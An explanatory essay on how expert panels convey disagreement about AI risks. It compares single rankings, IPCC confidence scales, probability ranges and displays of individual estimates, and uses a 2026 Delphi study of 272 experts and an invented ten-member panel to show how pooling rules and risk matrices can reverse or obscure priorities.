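# Confidence scales, probability ranges and disagreement distributions as alternatives to ranking AI risks

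## How expert panels report on AI risks

Governments, international bodies and research teams ask expert panels to judge what harm artificial intelligence (AI) could do, how probable that harm is and how bad it would be. Members usually come from several fields, such as machine learning, computer security, economics and law. Their readers have limited budgets and little time, and mostly want to know which dangers to deal with first, so the panel has to condense many separate judgements into a short message, often a single ranked list. The panel's choice of format strongly affects how much of its members' disagreement readers see.

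*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces its series of scientific reviews to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments wanted an account of AI risks that would let institutions act in proportion to severity and likelihood. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI. The report describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In the meantime, policymakers rely on expert judgement, and experts have the most room to disagree on these questions because the data that might settle them do not exist yet.

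### Hazard, risk, likelihood and severity

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity if it does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an AI system is safe enough to use, takes both definitions from safety engineering. The European Union's AI Act defines risk the same way, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. "Likelihood" here means the probability that the harm occurs.

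Safety engineers record the severity and likelihood of a hazard separately. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias that harms some groups or favours others. It grades the severity of this hazard as "critical", which covers physical or mental injury to multiple people, and lists the likelihood separately. Experts on a panel may agree that an event would be a disaster but differ enormously over whether it will happen, or agree on the probability but dispute the damage. Asking them to name the "most serious" hazard combines these two kinds of disagreement.

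### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation is the systematic collection of experts' judgements about something uncertain. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that the judgements should be carefully reasoned and within the expert's own field. They often take the form of subjective probability distributions, which spread the expert's degree of belief over the possible answers. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, would restrict the method to cases where the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision.

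Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate change, illustrates the technique with a colleague's drive to the airport. The interviewer starts with the extremes. The colleague knows the road well but first gives 45 minutes as the longest the drive could take. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for a minimum and for the probability of various times in between. The best estimate comes last, because people who start from a central figure tend to stay too close to it.

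Morgan warns that extensive knowledge of a topic may give little basis for predicting it, and that the doubt grows as outcomes depend more on individual and social behaviour. This warning applies to an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, which would depend partly on what companies, governments and attackers do. Morgan also distinguishes expert elicitation from polling. Elicitation aims to cover the range of responsible expert views, so the organisers pick people who represent each major school of thought. If a panel then splits five to five, the split may reflect whom the organisers invited, so it is poor evidence that the field is evenly divided.

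In a Delphi study, experts answer questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes its purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features: nobody learns who gave which opinion, the organisers control the feedback between rounds, and the group's answer is a statistic calculated from the individual answers. Researchers still use the method to study AI, most recently with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

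An early RAND study happened to ask about AI as well. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, describes how a panel estimated the year in which a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. It went as follows:

1. Each expert named a year. Some answers were as late as 2100.
2. The organisers sent back the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the interval that holds the middle half of the answers). Experts could revise, and anyone whose new answer fell outside that interval had to give a reason.
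3. The experts received a summary of those reasons and revised again. Anyone still outside the interval had to explain why the opposing argument had failed to persuade them.
4. These criticisms went round the panel, and everyone had a last chance to change their answer.

The final median was 1990, with an interquartile range from 1985 to 2000. The panelists' estimates had moved much closer together, but the panel was wrong, since no such machine existed in 2000.

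Helmer attributes the convergence to convincing arguments, but also reports that having to justify an extreme answer moved people without strong convictions towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument stayed put. That pressure would narrow the spread even if nobody had learned anything. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) give a related warning to authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* cautions that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. A panel that keeps those first answers can at least show how much of its agreement came after discussion.

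In a few of the RAND studies, the answers clustered around two separate values instead of converging. Helmer suspected that the two camps were using different data or interpreting the same data differently, and thought that further rounds might identify the cause. Even if they did not, the exercise would have clarified each side's reasoning. When a panel draws on several disciplines, the split and the reasoning behind it are worth reporting alongside the median, which shows neither.

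### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Calibrated language uses words for uncertainty that a published scale defines in advance. The best-known example is the IPCC's scale, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Without a scale, such words are close to useless as measurements. Morgan reports that when senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on "likely", the lowest probability they would still call "likely" varied between advisers by a factor of about ten thousand.

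A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Good forecasting doesn't require a published confidence scale, and a panel can follow its scale exactly and still be badly calibrated. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. There are none for a catastrophe that has never happened, so policymakers usually cannot find out which members of an AI panel deserve the most trust on the question that matters most.

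### Imprecision and conflict

Experts can leave a policymaker uncertain through imprecision, when they agree that the answer is known only within wide limits, or through conflict, when they give different answers that each may hold firmly. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) call imprecision "ambiguity" in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* and illustrate the difference with rain forecasts. Two forecasters may agree that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.5, or one may say 0.3 and the other 0.5. The same distinction applies to expert estimates of an AI hazard.

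Imprecision:

- A security researcher puts the probability of a catastrophe somewhere between 5% and 30%.
- An economist also puts it somewhere between 5% and 30%.

Conflict:

- A security researcher puts the probability at 5%.
- An economist puts it at 30%.

A panel could summarise either pair as "5–30%", and readers could not tell which pair the summary described. But the useful question for the imprecise pair is what research would narrow the limits, while for the conflicting pair it is what the economist and the security researcher each know or assume that the other does not. Averaging is also riskier for the conflicting pair. Morgan points out that when experts rely on very different models of how the world works, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty also occur together. If one expert says 1–5% and another says 20–60%,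 both estimates are imprecise and they still conflict.

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally prefer vague messages that agree to messages that conflict, and judge conflicting sources less credible. A panel worried about its authority may therefore prefer a vague joint statement to an honest account of its disagreement. How far real panels act on that incentive is a separate question. O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, writes that the IPCC communicates the uncertainty of its models and, "to an extent", the uncertainty that comes from conflict between experts. It generally does not assess the uncertainty that comes from who happens to carry out the assessment.

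### Four formats and one test

Panels can choose among four main formats for their message:

- A single ranking is one ordered list of hazards that stands for the view of the whole panel.
- Confidence and likelihood terms are words on published scales: a confidence level, such as "medium confidence", is a verbal judgement of how well evidence and agreement support a finding and is not a probability, whereas a likelihood term, such as "likely", stands for a stated band of probability.
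- A probability range is a lower and an upper figure for a probability, together with an account of what the two ends represent.
- A disagreement distribution is a display of the individual experts' estimates, or of their spread, in place of one pooled figure.

A format represents a divided panel faithfully if someone who reads only the published message can tell that the panel is split, how wide the split is, who is on each side, and whether the disagreement is about facts or values.

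Readers told only that "some experts disagreed" can't tell whether the dissenters' estimates were a few percentage points from the majority's or a thousand times lower. A policymaker deciding whether to spend money on a hazard would treat those cases very differently.

A Delphi study withholds its members' names, but their disciplines are often enough to show who is on each side. If the split follows disciplines, the two groups may have learned from different evidence, and a minister can question someone from each. Any average then also depends on how many people from each discipline the organisers invited. The make-up of the panel is less of a worry if members of every discipline appear on both sides.

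Better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about facts, such as how often attackers will succeed, but not disagreements about values. Saeri and colleagues classify most disputes over who should be responsible for an AI risk as disagreements about values. More research is a sensible response to a factual dispute, but it mostly delays decisions about values, because those decisions belong to whoever has the authority to make them.

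If a panel's organisers never recorded its members' disciplines or the reasons for their views, no reporting format can recover them. Mastrandrea and colleagues accordingly tell IPCC authors to decide early where they may need to describe a range of views and where they need a collective one. However, O'Reilly notes that specialised uncertainty language already makes IPCC reports hard for lay readers to follow, and a message that preserved all of this detail might go unread.

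### An invented panel

An invented panel of ten experts, five from discipline X and five from discipline Y, allows the formats to be compared on the same data. Each expert gives a single probability that each hazard will cause a catastrophe within ten years, and all ten use the same definition of a catastrophe. Hazard A is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Hazard B is a cyberattack on infrastructure. For hazard B, estimates from both disciplines are spread throughout the panel's range.

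Invented data: probability of a catastrophe within ten years

| Hazard | Experts | Individual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A: loss of control of AI systems | Discipline X (five experts) | 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| A: loss of control of AI systems | Discipline Y (five experts) | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% |
| B: cyberattack on infrastructure | Both disciplines, no split (ten experts) | 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 12% |

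## What a single ranking of AI risks conveys and leaves out

Most readers encountered the 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues as a list of five top risks. The researchers collected far more than that, so their study is a good example of how expert judgements become a ranking.

### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some were invited and others nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers along with anonymous comments.

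The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years, by spreading 100 points over the levels. MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that led the study with the University of Queensland, publishes the full scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here:

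| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

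The other eight kinds of harm include damage to privacy and to democratic norms. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

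The ranking uses mean severity, a weighted average of the five severity levels, which are numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has 20% of the points on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. Multiplying each share by the number of its level and adding the results gives a score of 2.55 (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25).

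These five risks scored highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
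| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

The intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the individual experts disagreed.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% mean probability of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and inequality and power centralisation at 11% each. These figures should not be added together because, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out, the categories overlap and the probabilities are not independent.

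### Why the order is weak

The top five scores differ by at most 0.05. Moving five of the 100 points up one level would close that gap. Pragmatic mitigations by governments lowered the typical risk's score by 0.44, about nine times the gap between first place and fifth. The five intervals for catastrophic probability also overlap, with all of them including the values between 17% and 18%.

Different groups of experts also rated different risks. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If experts on false information are less willing to give high ratings than experts on dangerous capabilities, false information will rank lower even if the two risks are equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. A fairer comparison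 of two risks would use only the experts who rated both.

Mean severity also treats the five levels as equally spaced, even though moving from level 2 to level 3 means going from no deaths to at most 99, while moving from level 4 to level 5 can add many millions. Suppose experts are certain that one risk will cause substantial harm, and think another has an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Both score 3.0, even though the second is far worse in expected deaths.

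Some risks on the list cause or overlap with others. Competitive dynamics means developers or states racing to deploy AI. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a race leads to a cyberattack, the same damage could count under both headings. Dangerous capabilities and weapons also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Merging or splitting such categories would change the ranking even if the experts' views of the risks stayed the same.

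Different measures give different orders as well. The researchers asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, and the leaders were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Nearly three-quarters of the experts left the top-ranked risk out of their choices. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own field, or may have cared about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The team did not ask experts to rank all 24 risks, partly because people who tested the survey found it artificial to rank anything beyond the top few.

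A reader who sees only the list can't tell which measure produced it. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) took the five risks with the highest mean severity, sorted them by catastrophic probability and called them the "top five concerns". This list matches none of the study's own rankings. Ranking by votes would replace two of the five risks. In a ranking by catastrophic probability, false information would come seventh at best, because AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) are both ahead of it.

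The headline of the same article reported the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities as "one in five" scientists. But 21.5% is the average probability the experts gave. It would be the same if every expert had answered 21.5% or if about a fifth had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a results page for the study, describes the figure as the percentage who "chose" catastrophic, which makes this mistake easy to make.

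### Where the experts disagreed

Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's disagreement about severity was largest over the worst outcomes. Most experts' average scores were close to "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". The disagreement was greater for AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate, than for risks with precedents such as cybercrime. Dangerous capabilities and power centralisation are both in the top five, so the list leaves out large disagreements about risks where a policymaker would most want to know of them.

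The experts' comments on misalignment suggest what such a split looks like. Between rounds, participants received an AI-written summary of each other's reasoning, which described one group that thought misalignment unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic" and another that found it implausible with current AI designs. Two such groups could produce numbers much like those for hazard A in the invented panel.

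The study also asked experts how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matching the median. Experts agreed much more at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the combinations with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

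The researchers regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They regard disputes about responsibility as mostly normative (about values). One such dispute is whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by interacting AI systems, which depends on how much blame they deserve for a distant role in causing it.

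Disagreement about severity is harder to classify because it can involve both facts and values. The chance of a million deaths is a factual matter, but the scale also puts a million deaths on the same level as "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The organisers made that value judgement for everyone when they wrote the scale, and Saeri and colleagues note that the two outcomes may not be equivalent. Experts who consider lock-in far worse than a million deaths could not express this in points, so the survey could not record some normative disagreement.

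The experts could not agree on what the question about AI welfare meant, because the scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to infer from its low ratings that it is unimportant. A simple ranking of all 24 risks would have put it near the bottom without that warning.

The study does not show whether these splits follow disciplines. Its description of the panel covers region, employer, gender and areas of AI risk, but not academic field. The researchers have published their data, so others can at least look for splits by the characteristics the survey recorded.

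### How the pooling rule can reverse the order

To rank hazards, a panel first has to combine its members' estimates for each hazard into one number, using a formula called the pooling rule. The invented panel shows how much the ranking depends on this rule. Its two disciplines' estimates differ widely for hazard A, loss of control, but not for hazard B, a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The **mean** is the sum of the ten estimates divided by ten. The estimates for hazard A add up to 115.86%, so the mean is 11.6%. For hazard B they add up to 66%, so the mean is 6.6%.

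The median of ten experts' estimates is halfway between the fifth and sixth when the estimates are sorted by size. For hazard A, these are 0.5% and 10%, so the median is 5.25%. For hazard B, both are 6%, so the median is 6%.

**Geometric mean of odds.** This takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and a probability of 0.1% becomes about 0.001.
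2. Multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root. For hazard A the product is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ and its tenth root is 0.0153. For hazard B the product is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² and its tenth root is 0.0655.
3. Convert back to a probability with odds / (1 + odds). Hazard A comes out at 1.5% and hazard B at 6.1%.

| Pooling rule | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 6.6% | A |
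| Median | 5.25% | 6% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 6.1% | B |

The same ten people with the same beliefs can therefore produce either ranking, depending on how their estimates are combined. Hazard B's figure barely changes because the experts roughly agree about it. Hazard A's figure varies almost eightfold, and its median and geometric mean of odds both fall between 0.5% and 10%, where no expert's estimate lies.

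Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it. The mean is the right answer for a policymaker who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to have the correct probability. But high estimates dominate it. If all five experts from discipline Y had answered zero, the mean for hazard A would still be 11.5%, so whether those experts consider the danger small or non-existent barely affects the mean.

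The geometric mean of odds compares probabilities by their ratios, so the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% counts for about as much as the difference between 1% and 10%. Another advantage is that if a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. Its weakness is that a single expert who answers 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the others answer.

The median resists extreme answers, so it is a sensible choice when the worry is a few careless respondents. When a panel is split down the middle, however, the median depends heavily on who is invited. Suppose the organisers add an eleventh expert, whose estimate for hazard A falls within the range given by others in the same discipline. The median for hazard A rises to 10% if the new expert comes from discipline X and drops to 0.5% or less if the expert comes from discipline Y. The median for hazard B stays at 6%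 either way, so a single invitation determines which hazard ranks first.

Choosing a rule for combining expert estimates therefore requires interpreting the experts' disagreement, and the data don't determine which interpretation is right. Saeri and colleagues report means for catastrophic probability, which are most sensitive to high estimates, and their experts also disagreed most at the high end. Another rule might well give a different order.

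### Uncertainty in the ranks themselves

Statisticians met a similar problem with league tables of schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, stressed that comparisons of institutions must account for uncertainty in the underlying estimates. A hospital's true performance might be close to that of the hospitals ranked near it, and its position would then be partly luck.

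One remedy is to calculate an interval for the rank as well as for the score. *csranks* (2024) introduces software that does this, for uses such as ranking countries by their students' test results. It draws on work by Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm. A simple version of the method counts how many other risks on the list are clearly worse than a given risk and how many are clearly less bad. In a list of ten, if two are clearly worse and three are clearly less bad, the risk could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

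The order of the Delphi study's top five risks by catastrophic probability is uncertain, according to a rough calculation that treats the raters of each risk as a separate random sample. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points. Because that interval excludes zero, the two risks can be told apart even though their individual intervals overlap. Weapons and false information can only just be told apart, and the other eight pairs cannot be. Making ten comparisons also raises the chance that at least one difference looks clear by luck. After the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for this, none of the ten differences is clear, and each of the five risks could hold any position from first to fifth.

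The calculation probably overstates the uncertainty slightly, because many experts rated several risks and comparing each expert's own ratings would remove some of the noise. Even so, the data give little support for any particular order among the five risks.

For the invented panel, the mean for hazard A is 5 points above the mean for hazard B, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 points, so either hazard could rank first. The interval also depends on the assumption that panel members are a random sample of some larger group, which is often false for expert panels. When organisers pick people to represent schools of thought, as Morgan recommends, it is unclear what a larger sample would consist of. Rank intervals also give no information about the choice of pooling rule, which has to be made before they are calculated.

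### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The colour of a hazard's cell gives its priority. This method at least keeps likelihood and severity separate until the last step, but the broad bands lose a lot of information, and the resulting priority can be plainly wrong.

A small matrix might have two bands for likelihood, divided at 10%, and two for financial loss, divided at $100 million. Hazards high on both are red, those low on both are green, and the rest are amber.

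| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 11% | $110 million | $12 million | Red |
| D | 9% | $9 billion | $810 million | Amber |
| E | 11% | $2 million | $0.2 million | Amber |

Hazard C gets higher priority than hazard D, although D's expected loss is 67 times as large. Hazards D and E get the same colour, although their expected losses differ by a factor of more than 3,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls the first kind of error "risk inversion" and illustrates it with a fuel-leak example from Cox's "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices". Finer bands reduce these errors but can't remove them. The errors are worst when the rarest hazards do the most damage, which could easily be true of AI catastrophes. In such cases, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

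A risk matrix can't show a split panel either, because each hazard gets one cell. If the boundary between likelihood bands is 10%, the experts from discipline X would all put hazard A in the upper band and those from discipline Y would all put it in the lower one. Somebody has to choose one band, and the finished matrix looks the same as if all the experts had agreed.

The Delphi team's own *Severity × Likelihood* chart plots each risk at an exact position rather than in a coloured cell, which makes near-ties visible. One axis is mean severity and the other is the probability of at least substantial harm. MIT FutureTech describes the upper right as the area that needs immediate attention. But both axes come from the same 100 points, so a risk that scores high on one will usually score high on the other, and the chart gives less information than two independent measures would.

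### The case for ranking

Governments can't give 24 risks equal attention. Saeri and colleagues cite two widely used guides to support setting priorities. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that organisations have to triage because their resources are finite and risks differ in severity. The international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to prioritise risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spend in proportion to expected harm.

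A ministry that receives a list of 24 unranked risks will still fund some before others, and may choose them based on news coverage or pressure from lobbyists. An explicit ranking can at least be criticized. It also gives busy people somewhere to start. Slattery makes roughly this defense of the study in Burnham's article, describing the results as "things that experts think are worth paying attention to now" rather than predictions.

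Some of the Delphi study's priorities are consistent across measures. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are all among the five risks with the highest mean severity, the five most common top concerns, and the five whose chance of catastrophe stays above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. A minister could reasonably prioritise these three without accepting any particular order among them. A ranking is also more reliable for separating the top from the bottom than for choosing between second and third place, because risks far apart on the list are easier to tell apart than neighbours.

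A ranking of AI risks doesn't show a government where its money would achieve most, because that also depends on which measures work and what they cost. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about either, but their two scenarios give a hint. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, while the estimate for environmental harm stayed at 12%. Perhaps experts think that races between developers are easier to slow down than data centres' energy use. But the researchers caution that risks with higher starting estimates also had more room to fall.

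### Tiers and rank intervals

One compromise is to group risks into tiers instead of publishing exact positions. Tiers keep readers from reading meaning into a gap of 0.05, and a ministry can still see where to begin. They work best when the scores form natural clusters. Otherwise, risks with nearly equal scores can land in different tiers, which implies a precision the scores don't have.

The Delphi study's 10% line puts 18 of 24 risks in the upper group, so it does little to narrow down priorities. Saeri and colleagues describe the line as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could push risks across it. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so that risk's place in the upper group is uncertain even on the current scale.

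With the invented panel, tiers are more useful if the organisers try several pooling rules. If the tiers are "below 5%", "5–10%" and "above 10%", hazard B falls in the middle tier under all three rules, but hazard A falls in the top tier with the mean, the middle tier with the median and the bottom tier with the geometric mean of odds. If the panel published all three results instead of only one, readers would see that hazard A's tier depends on the choice of formula and would have a strong reason to ask about the estimates behind it.

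Rank intervals give a weaker hint of disagreement. On the invented panel's data, the accurate interval for each hazard would be "first or second". But a panel whose ten members all considered the two hazards about equally dangerous would publish the same intervals. A minister advised by that panel could fund work on either hazard first without much objection from the experts. On the invented panel, all five experts from discipline Y would object to putting hazard A first, and at least four of the five from discipline X would object to putting it second.

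## Confidence levels: evidence and agreement on the IPCC scale

IPCC reports record whether experts agree, which a ranking has no place to show. For each key finding, they rate the strength of the evidence and the agreement among scientists, then usually merge the two ratings into one confidence level. This merging can hide disagreement among scientists from policymakers.

### How authors reach a confidence level

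The rules come from the 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues. Several of its writers explained how to apply them a year later, in Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011), *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties*. The team responsible for a chapter works through these steps:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence can include data, theory, model results and formally elicited expert judgement. It is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way.
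2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. If possible, combine the two ratings into a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high.
4. If the evidence supports a probability, state it in figures or with a likelihood term. Confidence should normally be high or very high before authors do this.
5. Write a traceable account, which explains in the chapter how the team judged the evidence and the agreement.

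"Agreement" here means consensus across the scientific community, not among the chapter's authors, who could unanimously rate a finding "low agreement". It also differs from consistency, since a few weak studies can point the same way without producing a consensus. But evidence that supports competing explanations counts as less consistent, so a single dispute can lower both the evidence and agreement ratings.

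The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, which determines what authors may publish:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level or probability |
| Medium agreement | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | Confidence level if possible | Confidence level if possible |

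Where authors cannot settle on a confidence level, they publish the two ratings instead, for example "medium evidence, low agreement".

Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but the grid does not assign a level to each cell, so two teams may give different levels to findings in the same cell. The guidance also does not define "low" agreement. If seven experts accept a finding and three reject it, a team has to decide for itself whether agreement is low or medium. By contrast, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues set a numerical threshold for consensus in some of its ratings.

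Because a confidence level is not a probability, scientists might have high confidence that an event has only a 5% chance of happening, or low confidence in an estimate of 90%.

### Rules for divided experts

Under the guidance, teams should decide early where to describe a range of views, and should agree on a "moderated and balanced process" for making that choice before a specific dispute comes up. This is sensible because people who already know their side in a dispute can tell which procedure would favour them.

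Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that if team members don't write down their own assessments before the group talks, important views may get too little discussion and the final range may be too narrow. They also advise teams to notice when members are changing their minds in response to the group, and to leave time to review those changes. However, the guidance doesn't require teams to publish the first assessments, so readers may never find out how far apart the members were at the start.

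Authors should give only the evidence and agreement ratings when evidence is limited and agreement is low, when a quantity is ambiguous, or when nobody understands well what determines it. These rules are the most useful for a split panel, because "limited evidence, low agreement" at least shows that experts disagree. Authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for subjects of major concern, which would surely include a possible AI catastrophe, and explain why they are presenting such findings.

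The guidance also allows authors to survey experts formally and publish a graph of the resulting probability distribution, or of several distributions. Such a graph would work well for showing two camps. But authors should have high or very high confidence in what they show, which is difficult when experts disagree sharply, so the divided panels that most need the graph are the least likely to meet this condition.

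That leaves the traceable account as the main place to record dissent. Where scientists hold diverse views, it should set out the range of explanations, and each key finding in a chapter's executive summary should point to the section that contains the account. A minister reading the much shorter Summary for Policymakers would have to look up the chapter to find it.

A thorough account also takes a lot of work. *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) describes a Dutch project that traced the assumptions behind two environmental indicators. The first, the change in the length of the growing season, depended on 19 assumptions across seven steps, and the second, deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone, depended on 18 across five. Swart and colleagues considered it "next to impossible" for IPCC teams to do this for every indicator they report.

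### How the scale developed

Only the physical scientists used formal uncertainty language in the IPCC's first assessment, according to O'Reilly's history in *Uncertainty*. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. A shorter note for the fourth assessment let each working group choose the approach that suited its literature. Confidence levels then still had numbers attached, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance", which made them hard to distinguish from likelihood terms.

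In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an international body of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's methods. It recommended that every working group rate the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, as the mitigation group already did. The IPCC's 2010 guidance followed this advice and expressed confidence only in words. The fifth and sixth assessments both used this guidance.

The IPCC does not appear to have revised the guidance for the seventh assessment. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a February workshop, still cites the 2010 note and reproduces its grid. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and assess the literature by a fixed method, could strengthen uncertainty assessments. Drafting has gone ahead in the meantime, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the physical-science group's first draft for August to October.

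Mastrandrea is now among those proposing changes. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, find that confidence statements often come from expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. They want authors who assess how well climate policies have worked to base confidence on systematic reviews. Other experts could then check a rating, but two camps that interpret the same review differently would still disagree.

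### Three working groups and one scale

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways of limiting climate change). They share an uncertainty scale, so it has long been tested across disciplines.

The groups did not use the guidance in the same way. Swart and colleagues report that in the third assessment, the physical scientists concentrated on probabilities and the impacts group on confidence levels. The mitigation group, mainly economists and other social scientists, hardly used the guidance. In the fourth assessment, they adopted a common approach but rated only evidence and agreement.

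Swart and colleagues, three of whom had written for the mitigation group, think there were good reasons for this. Natural scientists can often treat probability as a property of the system they study and estimate it from many observations. Social scientists can rarely repeat experiments, and they study people whose goals for the future affect what they do now. Swart and colleagues expect researchers to ignore a vocabulary that makes sense only within another discipline's view of knowledge. They would rather let the groups differ openly and have each explain what kind of uncertainty it faces.

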